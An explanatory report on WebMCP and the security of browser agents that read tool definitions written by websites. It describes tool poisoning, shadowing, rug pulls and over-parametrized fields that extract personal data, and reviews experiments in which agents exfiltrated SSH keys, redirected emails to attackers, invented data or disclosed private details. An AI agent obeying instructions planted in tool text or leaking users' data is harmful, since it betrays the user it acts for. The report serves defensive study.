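# Prompt injection and permissions when AI agents read tool descriptions written by websites

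## How websites offer tools to browser agents

A browser agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts on web pages for its user, for example by searching a shop's catalogue, filling in a form or booking a trip. Web pages are designed for people, so the agent has had to look at a screenshot or read the page's code, work out which box takes the date, and imitate clicks and typing. Engineers at Google and Microsoft are drafting an alternative, a browser interface named WebMCP, through which a website can offer agents *tools*. A tool is a function that the agent calls directly. It comes with a description in ordinary language, written by the website, that the agent reads before it decides what to do. This creates a security problem, because whoever runs the site, or has broken into it, can put text in front of a program that acts with the user's rights.

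### One booking, step by step

Suppose a restaurant's page offers a single tool for booking tables. A user has the page open and asks the agent for a table for two on Friday at eight.

The page must first register the tool. As it loads, its JavaScript calls `registerTool` on `document.modelContext`, an object that the browser provides. The call passes a name (say, `book_table`), a description ("Reserve a table for a given date, time and party size"), a list of parameters with their types, and the function that makes the booking. Google's introduction, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*, gives a similar example, a tool that reserves a half-hour consultation and takes a date, a time, a name and an email address.

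The browser collects the page's tools and gives them to the agent along with the page's address and title. This list changes as the user navigates. On the demonstration hotel site in Cloudflare's *WebMCP*, a tool for filtering results appears only after a search for Paris loads the results page. Some pages register their tools late, after fetching data from a server, and from Chrome 160 they can signal agents to wait. *Imperative API*, Google's reference for the JavaScript interface, gives a ten-second limit for this wait (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026).

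The agent then copies the tool definition, which is all it has received about the tool, into the model's context. The context is the text from which a language model produces its next words. It now contains the agent developer's standing instructions, the user's request, perhaps some text from the page, and the restaurant's sentence about reserving tables.

The model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then either writes an ordinary reply or calls a tool. A definition gives the tool's name, description and parameters but not the function's code, so the model can connect "a table for two on Friday" with `book_table` only through their wording. If it chooses the tool, it writes out the tool's name and a set of arguments, in this case the date, the time (20:00) and the number of people (two).

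The browser passes those arguments to the restaurant's function, which runs inside the open page, with the page's current state and the user's login. The function books the table and returns a value, called the tool result, which might be a short sentence with a reservation number. The agent adds the result to the context, and the model reads it before answering the user or taking another step. Text from the site has now entered the context at least twice, before and after the call.

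A site can also require the user to act during the sequence. The last tool in the hotel demonstration waits until the user presses a confirmation button on the page.

### What a tool definition contains

Klepper and Beaufort list the fields a site can set and the record an agent gets when it asks for the page's tools. Comparing the two shows how much of the record comes from the site.

| Field | What it holds | Who writes it | Who reads or uses it |
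|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `title` | An identifier and a readable label | The site | The model; the user, if the agent displays them |
| `description` | Free text on what the tool does and when to call it | The site | The model |
| `inputSchema` | The parameters, their types and allowed values, with a free-text description of each | The site | The model, which writes arguments to fit |
| `outputSchema` (from Chrome 159) | The expected shape of the result | The site | The model, and the agent's own code, which can check the result against it |
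| `annotations` | Yes-or-no labels, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing | The site | The agent and the browser |
| `origin`, `source` | Where the tool comes from | The browser | The agent |
| `execute` | The code that runs | The site | The browser, which runs it; the agent does not receive it |

The site writes everything in the tool definition except the origin and source. Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's browser engine, emphasized this in its response to the proposal. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team points out that agents select tools by their names and descriptions, and that nobody can verify these, according to the WebMCP specification itself. The `description` field is the obvious place for free text, but each parameter can also have a description, and the model reads those too.

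A website's owner may not have written, or even read, the tool descriptions that agents read there. In August 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify switched on ten WebMCP tools for every shop that uses its standard Liquid templates, and it chose the tools and wrote the descriptions itself. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, previewed a service that adds WebMCP to a site at the edge of Cloudflare's network, without changing the site's own code.

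A website can define a tool in two ways. The restaurant used JavaScript, which the documentation calls the imperative interface. It could instead have marked up its existing booking form with the HTML attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription` on the form and `toolparamdescription` on each field. The browser then builds the definition and the schema from the form, as *What Is WebMCP?* explains. This declarative interface suits tasks that look like forms, but not tasks such as filtering a list on the page or adding a layer in a picture editor, and developers have used JavaScript far more. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) is the review thread of a panel that examines new web features for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In it, Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer and one of the draft's editors, reports that by early August developers in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about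 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. Because a page registers its tools again on each load, a few busy shops could account for a large part of the total, but they probably don't explain the whole gap.

### Where the agent sits

The agent in the restaurant example may be part of the browser, like ChatGPT in the browser that OpenAI builds into its desktop app. It may also be an extension that the user has installed, or a chat assistant that the site runs on its own page. The site's assistant can use a script to list the page's tools with `getTools` and run them with `executeTool`.

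A website can also put the assistant in an embedded frame, a separate web page that the browser displays inside the main one. A restaurant might do this with a chat assistant it rents from another company. The restaurant's tools are visible to the frame only if the restaurant has named the frame's origin as allowed.

Some agents run outside the browser. Cloudflare's instructions show how to connect programs such as Claude Code or Cursor to a remote browser through Chrome's debugging interface, where they can list and run a page's tools. Farolino told the W3C reviewers that WebMCP cannot check whether a human is controlling the browser.

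All of these count here as browser agents when they act on web pages. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, uses a narrower term, "browser's agent", for agents built into the browser or running in it as an extension.

### The user's login, and the missing act of connection

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, which attaches it to later requests so that the server can identify the user. A WebMCP tool runs inside the page, so its requests carry the same cookie and the server treats them as the user's. If the user is allowed to cancel orders, a tool can cancel them too, and the agent needs no password or key of its own. *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* confirms that OpenAI's agent works this way, using the page's current state and the user's signed-in session. It also warns that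 tools may expose functions that the visible page does not have.

A dishonest restaurant gains little when its own tool runs under the user's restaurant login, since its scripts could already do anything on the site that the login allows. It has more to gain from what the agent knows or can do elsewhere. The login is a greater risk on honest sites where the user has something to lose, such as a shop with a stored card or a company's document system. If text from a third party on such a site steers the agent, the agent can call the site's genuine tools, and the server would normally accept those calls because they use the user's login.

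WebMCP takes its name and the shape of its tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic that connects AI applications to tools on servers. The two differ in who decides to trust whom. With MCP, a person makes that decision when a user adds a connector or a developer enters a server's address and credentials. According to MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026), an MCP server has its own login, through access tokens or keys, and any MCP client can reach it at any time, whereas a WebMCP tool exists only while its page is open and relies on the existing session.

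WebMCP removes the connection step. OpenAI tells its users that ChatGPT discovers a page's tools automatically, with no separate connection required. A visit is enough for ChatGPT to find the tools, but it asks for permission before it interacts with the website. That safeguard is specific to OpenAI's product, and another agent could lack it. Setting up an MCP server doesn't prove that the server is trustworthy, but it gives someone an occasion to ask who runs it. People routinely open web pages without asking, and an agent that follows links may open them with nobody watching.

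### Why text can act as an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content that an agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. For instance, a product review could include a sentence directing shopping agents to another product. The person who wrote it never talks to the agent. The agent fetches the review during an ordinary task, and the sentence enters its context along with everything else.

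Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive all their input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool definitions, the page text and the tool results. Developers put special markers between these parts and train models to give some parts more authority than others. This reduces the chance that a model will obey the wrong part but does not eliminate it. No component inside the model stops a token in a product review from influencing the next action, and developers could not simply add one, because the model has to let the review influence it in order to summarise it.

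Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago, when visitors typed commands into search boxes and poorly written programs ran them. They solved it by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because they process instructions and other text as the same kind of input and distinguish them by context, which an attacker can partly supply.

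A tool definition is more delicate than an ordinary page because the agent is supposed to rely on its description to decide when and how to call the tool. Planting an attacker's instructions there is called *tool poisoning*, a form of indirect prompt injection. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration page, advertises tools as more secure than reading the page, which it calls vulnerable to prompt injection. Tools may reduce the risk by giving the agent less stray text to read, but their descriptions and results are also text from the site. Google's security guidance for agents lists malicious descriptions and contaminated results among the injection risks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*.

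### What the browser's usual walls do and do not cover

Sites whose owners do not trust one another have long had their code run in the same browser, so browsers group pages by *origin*, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read the pages or stored data of another unless that other origin allows it. For example, a script on a restaurant's page cannot read the webmail that the user has open in the next tab.

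The policy separates origins but not pieces of code within the same origin. A third-party script, which is code from another company that a page loads for advertising or statistics, runs under the page's origin with the same powers as the page's own code.

WebMCP follows these boundaries by default. A page that asks for tools gets only those of its own origin, and sharing across origins requires consent on both sides. But the agent can hold text from different origins in a single context. For example, it may have read the user's mail a minute ago and now be reading a restaurant's page. The restaurant's script still cannot read the mail, but the restaurant could obtain its contents if text on the page gets the agent to pass them on.

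In the August discussion with the W3C's reviewers, Farolino defended WebMCP. He argued that no web interface could stop an agent from reading someone's email and entering the details on the wrong site, that agents already run this risk on ordinary pages, and that the remedy has to come from another layer. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, accepted part of this but replied that building WebMCP into browsers would make agents part of the web platform, and that doing so before the security questions were resolved would make matters worse. Farolino seems right that the remedy has to come from another layer, but a new channel for site-written text could still increase the risk.

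### From several prototypes to one draft

More than one person had the idea. Alex Nahas built MCP-B, an early implementation that influenced the later draft, and Jason McGhee published a proposal under the name WebMCP. The unofficial community guide *WebMCP* credits both, while martyn (2026), in *WebMCP*, a post for the software company Zuplo, calls Nahas the inventor. In July 2025, Google's engineers were discussing a "Script Tools API" in Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2025). W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) lists Nahas, McGhee, Brandon Walderman of Microsoft and Khushal Sagar of Google as attendees at the 18 September 2025 meeting of the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, which now publishes the draft. Walderman, Sagar and Farolino became its editors early in 2026.

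The community group draft states that it is neither a W3C Standard nor on the track to become one. Google opened WebMCP to developers for testing in February 2026 and began an *origin trial* with Chrome 149 in June, which lets sites that sign up use the unfinished feature with their ordinary visitors for a limited time. Klepper and Beaufort's reference still carried the origin trial label after its update of 26 November 2026. Microsoft also began a trial with Edge 150, but Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November 2026 as the trial's expiry date, so whether it is still running in December depends on a renewal.

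Older guides call the interface `navigator.modelContext` because it was first part of the browser's `navigator` object. The editors moved it to `document.modelContext` during 2026, reasoning that tools belong to a document and not to the browser. According to MCP Playground, Chrome 150 deprecated the old name. Farolino later removed it from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, in a change that Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 61186* reproduces.

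Other browser makers are divided. The Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the team's reasons: sites that agents find hard to use need better HTML semantics, which would also help people who use screen readers, and sites should not single out agents for different treatment. The community guide still listed Safari's position as "under discussion" on 5 November, but a signed statement from a team member is better evidence than the guide's listing. The position of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is less clear. Farolino reported that Mozilla supports the JavaScript interface, but the guide lists its formal position as undecided. The W3C's reviewers had not reached a common view by 19 August, when one of them asked the public to stop speculating about it.

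ChatGPT is the clearest example of an agent with WebMCP support that ordinary people can use. OpenAI added WebMCP to the desktop app's built-in browser on 25 August 2026, at first only with certain models and not for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT leaves out tools that come only from embedded content. Brave has experimental support in its assistant, Leo, and Meta has announced support for its display glasses, off by default. Google is less far along than its role in the draft would suggest. Chrome Labs describes an extension, "or, eventually, the browser itself", as collecting a page's tools for an agent. Far more websites currently offer tools than there are finished products that can call them.

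## How a tool description can give an agent orders

An agent reads the definitions of all the tools on a page before it calls any of them, so a tool it never calls can still affect what it does. Suppose the restaurant's page offers a second tool, beside `book_table`, that looks up nearby parking. Somebody has added a sentence to the parking tool's description claiming that every booking must include the guest's home address. The user only wants a table, and the agent never looks up parking. But the sentence is in the context when the model fills in the arguments for `book_table`, and if the model follows it, the agent sends the address to the restaurant.

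Ordinary malicious software has to run before it can do harm, but here the parking tool's code never runs. A safeguard that checks each call would therefore find only a call to the genuine booking tool.

A malicious instruction would not look out of place in a tool description, because honest descriptions set conditions too. For example, a shop may want agents to choose a delivery slot before checkout. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in mcp.so, a public registry of MCP servers. Four were demonstrations of the attack, and the other two involved an unintended risk that the paper calls tool confusion. One of the six instructs the model to finish its current task and then call another tool that marks an email as handled. That could be an attack, but it could equally be a programmer's way of keeping track of handled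 emails.

### From MCP servers to web pages

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a paper on automating such attacks, credits the pair with first revealing how severe the problem was in MCP.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer wrote a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained a hidden instruction to read the user's configuration file and private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and to pass their contents along in an extra parameter. When they connected the tool to Cursor, a programming assistant, its agent read the files and sent them. The agent asked the user for confirmation first, but the dialog hid most of the input, so the user appeared to be approving a simple addition.

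In another experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and showed the change only in the arguments of the call. They call this *shadowing* and note that it works even if the agent never uses the malicious tool. They also describe the *rug pull*, in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it.

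The company ran these demonstrations on a single product and reported no success rates. It also recommends its own security software as part of the remedy. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

Victor Huang of Microsoft applied the idea to websites in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025), a set of slides dated 10 November. He lists attacks through a tool's metadata or description as the first kind of prompt injection that WebMCP faces, and notes that people who work on MCP call this tool poisoning. His example puts the hostile instruction, a request for the user's location, in the *name* of a weather tool, so the description is not the only field that needs watching. A month later, his classification was on the community group's agenda, according to the minutes (W3C, 2025).

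The group returned to this point in April 2026 while discussing whether an embedded site's tools should be visible to the page that embeds it. Johann Hofmann was worried about a bank that offers tools for making transactions (W3C, 2026). He remarked that an attacker would only have to write something convincing enough for a prompt injection, not call the tool.

By June, Google was warning agent developers about "malicious manifests", its name for tool definitions with instructions hidden in names, parameters or descriptions (Chrome for Developers, 2026). It advises them to scan the descriptions before the agent executes any tool. This needs to happen first because a scan run only when a suspicious tool is called would miss shadowing.

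### How often poisoned descriptions worked in MCP

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement in *MCPTox*. They took 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. Their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, so the total is best treated as approximate. For each case, they put the poisoned definition in the model's instructions beside the server's genuine tools, submitted the request, and recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments.

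They counted an attack as successful only when the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, they scored it as a failure because they considered the attack no longer stealthy. The test therefore measures only the influence of text in a tool that never runs.

Across 20 model settings the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, while Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode switched off gave way in only 5.1% of cases. The design of the attack mattered too:

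- The most effective poisoned descriptions changed an argument in a call that the user did want, such as the recipient of an email. These succeeded 46.7% of the time.
- Other poisoned tools imitated a common function, such as telling the time, and steered the model to a more powerful tool when the user asked for that function. These reached 36.7%.
- The least effective ones posed as a background check that had to precede some ordinary operation. These reached 26.7%.

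Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is hard to notice because the call still matches the request. That seems right, and it is a problem for designing confirmations, since a user who expects to approve an email may not reread the address.

Models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the text, and in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool. A low score in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a hostile description from an honest one.

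The paper also argues that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Its results on reasoning support this, as switching on reasoning mode in the four Qwen3 models raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 than against the 8-billion one, and less often against the largest than against the 32-billion one.

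Wang and colleagues added standard attention-grabbing openers to the hostile text, but average success rose by only 2.0 or 2.6 points, depending on the opener. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an opener that marked the text as important cut the success of changed-argument attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%. An opener that told the model to disregard earlier instructions raised it slightly.

A poisoned description seems to need to give the agent a reason to act at a particular moment. To test this, Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attacks arrive in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The attacks' success rate fell to 0.1% or below. Their explanation is that a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description is one of many that have been in the context from the start. A bare command in a description doesn't specify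 when to act. The descriptions they wrote themselves included a trigger, an action and a plausible justification.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only one small model, Qwen3-8b. *MCP-ITP* repeats the finding but cites earlier work for it and shares two authors with MCPTox, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### Seven programs, four attacks

MCPTox tested models with a bare set of instructions, but people use models through products, which may add their own checks. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven MCP clients, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers, as of November 2025. The clients were Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow.

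They built four poisoned tools, each of which tried to make the agent do a different thing: read private files, log everything the user did with other tools, show a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script. Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, they rated 16 as safe, 7 as partly successful attacks and 5 as completely successful attacks. Four of those five were in Cursor and one was in Cline.

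The paper argues from this that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but its comparison does not really support so strong a claim. Cursor, by far the worst performer, ran with several models at its default settings, while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5. No attack succeeded completely against the three clients that used only that model (Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue).

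Some ratings also reflect the circumstances of the test. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because a text terminal can't hide a link's destination. Cursor and Cline failed the script test by running a script "when explicitly instructed", which is weaker evidence of vulnerability to tool poisoning than obeying a hidden instruction would be.

The inspection of the clients' features is more useful. Five of the seven clients accepted tool definitions without checking their text, and the other two made only partial checks. Claude Desktop and Cline showed all the parameters in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. By then, MCP had been public for a year, and Invariant Labs had published its warning seven months earlier.

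### What carries over to websites

The basic mechanism is the same for browser agents, but the targets are different. Several of the MCP attacks went after files and commands on the user's computer, which a browser agent may be unable to reach. Victor Huang assumes in his slides that attackers could instead target the user's identity, personal details such as browsing history or payment information, and material from several websites at once.

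Another difference is that the shadowing experiment and MCPTox placed a hostile definition among trusted tools that belonged to someone else, whereas under WebMCP's default rules a page's tools all come from one origin. A dishonest shop's descriptions would therefore mostly appear beside its own tools. They become more dangerous if the agent brings tools of its own, such as ones for reading email or opening other pages. An honest site on which a third-party script registers an extra tool is a closer parallel to the MCP experiments, because the hostile text appears beside the site's genuine checkout function.

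Rug pulls would be harder to spot with WebMCP. Invariant Labs recommends that MCP clients store a fingerprint of each tool description and compare it before use. But a WebMCP page's tools come and go as the user moves around the site, so a changed description is often normal, and an agent that raised an alarm at each change would raise many false ones.

The percentages should not be generalized beyond MCP, because the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, attacks written for MCP's tools and, in MCPTox, a prompt taken from MCP's own example code.

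### The same attack on WebMCP

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested WebMCP directly in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. They assumed that the attacker controls a third-party script on a legitimate site and uses it to register an additional tool. In a separate attack, which needs no persuasive text, the script replaced the site's own tools. The agents they tested ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

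The agents had four tasks:

- find an article about AI safety and save it to a knowledge base;
- fetch a week's sales figures, generate a report and email it to management;
- apply a coupon to a shopping cart and check out;
- check the version of a graphics driver and install an update.

Each task required a fixed sequence of three calls to genuine tools. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent called the attacker's tool with data from the task, which the tool immediately passed to the attacker's server. MCPTox would have counted the same behaviour as a failed attack, because the agent was supposed to leave the poisoned tool unused, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared.

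The main description attack added a tool described as a required step before one of the genuine tools. The attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and the agents still completed 81% of the tasks. The table shows this result alongside the study's other variations on an added tool.

| What the attacker's tool relied on | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
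|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description posing as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Similar instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 39% | 83% |
| Label claiming that policy requires the tool | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| Reminder that a genuine tool needs prepared input | 8% | 30% | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| `readOnlyHint` | 10% | 8% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
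| Neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The bottom row is a control in which the extra tool had a bland name and a bland description. The agents never called it, and they completed 81% of the tasks, the same share as under the main attack, so the attack does not seem to have reduced task completion. A user who received the report or the order as expected would have little reason to be suspicious, although Lee and colleagues did not test this with real users.

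No model was the safest against every attack. Claude resisted the main attack better than the others and ignored the long description in all 40 runs, but it was about as susceptible to the plausible name as GPT-5.4. Gemini was the least susceptible to the name but the most susceptible to the long description.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The main attack had a 72% success rate against GPT-4o and 78% against the newer GPT-5.4. Its success rate against Claude fell from 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% with Opus 4.6. The average fell from 74% to 59% between the two generations, but the newer average includes Gemini, which has no older counterpart in the comparison.

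The attacks succeeded much less often when the script added the tool later in the task. The main attack succeeded 82% of the time when the script added the tool before any sensitive information had entered the context, 62% when the agent held such information but had not taken its final action, and 28% just before the final action. The long description's success rate fell from 38% to 12% and then to zero. A tool that claims to belong earlier in a task is less useful to the agent when the task is nearly over. This gives an advantage to attackers who can get text onto the page as it loads, which a site that writes its own descriptions can always do.

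Lee and colleagues used a *polyfill*, a script that imitates a browser feature, instead of Chrome's own implementation. Their agent ran as a separate program outside the browser and called the models directly, so the figures don't show how a finished product such as ChatGPT would behave with its own safeguards. The study also covered only four tasks and three models, and the developers have since released newer models. It gives good evidence that a plain order in a WebMCP description can work, but its 59% figure is not an estimate of the risk to somebody browsing today.

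### Which part of the definition did the work

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate each field's effect by changing one or two fields at a time in a single scenario. The results look striking at first.

| Field carrying the attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral baseline) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
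| `readOnlyHint` | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Parameter descriptions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and `readOnlyHint` | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and parameter descriptions | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

According to the paper, `readOnlyHint`, the label for a tool that changes nothing, can steer an agent by itself. If true, this would be alarming because the label contains no instruction, so a scanner for hostile text would find nothing wrong.

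But the baseline's tool also had a different name, `diagnostic_probe`. The tool in every other row was named `audit_logger`, which sounds like a normal part of a company's procedures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the difference and report that a suggestive name can raise success considerably even with a neutral description. The experiment didn't test the name change alone, so the name may account for part of the 87%.

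The row for parameter descriptions offers a partial check, since it has the same name without the label. GPT-5.4 never called the tool there, which suggests that the name alone was not enough for that model and that the label contributed to its 60%. The row is less helpful for Claude. Adding parameter descriptions to a hostile description took Claude from 100% to zero, so that text may have reduced its calls here too and masked any effect of the name. For Gemini, the name could account for any or all of the 100%.

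But in the broader experiment, a tool that relied on `readOnlyHint` succeeded only 6% of the time across all four tasks. This tool had a different name and a description that presented it as a read-only check of data integrity, so the experiment was not an exact repeat. Even so, the gap between 87% and 6% is far too wide to attribute the higher figure to the label. The scores in the single-scenario experiment are also all multiples of 20%, so there may have been as few as five runs per model and condition.

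The paper is also inconsistent about the 39% result for a plausible name. In one place, it says the tool's description included a warning that reports may display incorrectly if the agent skips the tool. Elsewhere, it says there was no injected description and attributes the whole result to the name. If the warning was present, the result can't be attributed to the name alone.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that an attack needs both a suggestive name and an injected description. Their neutral condition removed both at once, so it can show only that an attack needs something to attract the agent. Their own account of the plausible-name result, 39% with no injected description, contradicts the claim that both are necessary.

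The evidence that injected orders work is strongest for the description field. Orders placed there worked in the single scenario and across the four tasks, but the success rate with Claude was 100% in the single scenario and 38% across the four tasks, which suggests that success depends heavily on the task. Wording also matters, since flatly claiming that a step was required worked far better than a reminder that another tool needs prepared input. The evidence is thinner for names and parameter descriptions, but an agent that scanned only the description would still be exposed to orders in both.

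### Would shorter descriptions be safer?

One proposed remedy, filed as issue 73 in the WebMCP project, is to cap the number of characters a site can use. Its supporters argue that a cap would leave attackers with fewer options by ruling out longer attacks that depend on techniques such as repetition, but they do not present it as a full solution.

The long-description experiment offers little support for this. Lee and colleagues surrounded their instruction with filler about security and privacy standards until the description reached 1,203 words. The attack succeeded 36% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the ordinary version. Only Gemini followed the instruction more often in the long version, at 72% compared with 62%. Claude never followed it in the long version, and they suggest that so much compliance language may have made the tool look less legitimate.

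The hostile instruction also sat within roughly the first 40 words, or around 240 characters at about six characters a word, counting spaces. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that site developers use no more than 500 characters for a tool description, 150 for a parameter description and 30 for a name. Browsers do not enforce these recommendations, but even an enforced 500-character limit would be about twice the length needed to fit the instruction.

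The effect of a length limit would depend largely on how the browser handled descriptions that exceeded it. If it rejected the tool, the attacker could submit a shorter description. If it cut the text off at the limit, it would remove the filler and keep the instruction, making the long attack similar to the more successful short one.

A cap would also need to cover the whole definition, because a site that could add unlimited parameters, each with a 150-character description, would still have plenty of space for instructions.

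The experiment does not show whether a length limit would help, because it tested padding with official-sounding filler, which is not the kind of long attack the proposal is meant to prevent. Repetition might work better than filler, in which case a limit would remove a real threat. Short descriptions are also easier for a person to read and take less computation for a classifier to scan. These are decent reasons for a limit, but the attacks that worked best in these experiments would be well under it.

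## Descriptions that mislead without giving orders

Tool poisoning depends on commands to the agent, which a filter can at least look for. But a site can also exploit an agent with a tool definition that contains no commands. It can add a parameter for the user's age, choose an ambiguous name, or describe its tool as the best available. A filter for injected commands would miss these, and honest sites write such things too.

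### A dress search with too many parameters

Victor Huang's slides include an example from WebMCP's documentation. A user asks an agent to find a dress but doesn't mention a size. The agent knows the user's size from stored personal information and may convert it to European units for the shop.

Huang then compares two versions of the shop's search tool. The first takes a size and a price, and the second also takes the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status. If the agent has this information and fills in every parameter it can, the shop learns whether the shopper is pregnant when she is only looking for a dress.

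Huang calls this fingerprinting through over-parametrization. Fingerprinting usually means recognising a visitor without a login, by an unusual combination of details such as screen size and installed fonts. He worries that sites could profile anonymous users without their consent.

Each of the extra parameters is plausible. Pregnancy matters to someone who wants a maternity dress, and location affects delivery. An agent therefore can't reject a parameter by its name alone. It has to judge whether the user's request needs the value, and a request for a black dress under £80 doesn't need any of these.

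The shop could also accurately mark the search tool with `readOnlyHint`, because a search changes nothing on the site. But the shop still receives whatever the agent puts in the arguments, so an agent that skips confirmation for read-only tools would disclose the pregnancy to the shop without asking the user.

### What agents disclose in web forms

The test by Lee and colleagues is close to Huang's example because its parameter descriptions encouraged the agent to include sensitive context. Only Gemini called the tool, but the task didn't require it, so the result doesn't show what GPT-5.4 or Claude would enter into a tool they needed, such as the only search tool on a shop's website.

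Experiments with ordinary forms are more informative. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built four simulated websites, for returning a product, booking a trip, applying for a job and registering as a patient. Each had a plain version and a persuasive version with the same required and optional fields. The persuasive version split the form into steps and added guidance suggesting that extra details could reduce follow-up or improve coordination, but it never told the agent to look anything up.

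They scored each completed task by how many categories of sensitive information the agent had submitted unnecessarily, and how sensitive those categories were. A score of 100% would mean the agent had disclosed every category. The table gives the range across six models, all run in the agent framework Browser Use.

| Task | Plain form | Persuasive form |
|---|---|---|
| Product return | 0–2.6% | 0–91.9% |
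| Travel booking | 0–6.1% | 32.4–59.5% |
| Job application | 9.7–22.6% | 17.7–64.2% |
| Patient registration | 31.3–77.1% | 53.4–81.3% |

On the product return, the disclosure rate rose from 2.6% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 85.8% for GPT-5.4. Three other models disclosed nothing on either version, but two of them finished only one or two of their ten runs on the persuasive site. Sonnet was the only model that refused to continue after noticing sensitive personal information in the user's files, which it did in four of its ten job applications.

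Cheong and colleagues score strictly, treating every optional field as unnecessary. That makes sense for a product return, but a patient may well want a clinic to have a relative's phone number. The persuasive version changed the layout as well as the wording, so the experiment can't show how much effect the wording had on its own.

In another experiment, the user gave the agent a short summary that lacked one required detail, which the agent could find elsewhere, for instance in the user's account pages. An agent looking for an order number may also read the order history and payment records, and all of this is in its context when it reaches the optional fields. Across three agent frameworks, the average score was 36.2% for the user's own information and 38.6% for information about other people, such as travelling companions. The paper summarises this as a disclosure rate of about 37%, but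 that figure is an average score among completed tasks, not the share of runs that leaked something.

Cheong and colleagues consider the missing detail the main cause of disclosure, but their evidence is mixed. The product return supports their view, since Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from zero to 58.1% when a detail was missing. But in the job application, Haiku and two Gemini models invented an email address in every run. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, perhaps because they had no gap to deal with and paid more attention to the site's guidance.

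With a complete summary and a plain form, the agents succeeded in 83.3% of runs and disclosed nothing unauthorised. But a user can't anticipate every field, because the site decides what to ask for.

### Disclosure through clicks and choices

Agents also give away personal details when no site is trying to obtain them. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), an early benchmark, tested whether web agents used sensitive information only when a task needed it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were all prone to using it unnecessarily.

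Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, sent agents to the live Amazon and eBay sites with shopping requests that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts about an invented person. One request for glucose test strips, for example, included the fact that the shopper was divorced. Across 1,080 sessions, they counted what the agents disclosed by typing and by clicking, scrolling or choosing filters. With GPT-4o and Browser Use on Amazon, they counted 905 explicit disclosures through actions and 182 through typed text.

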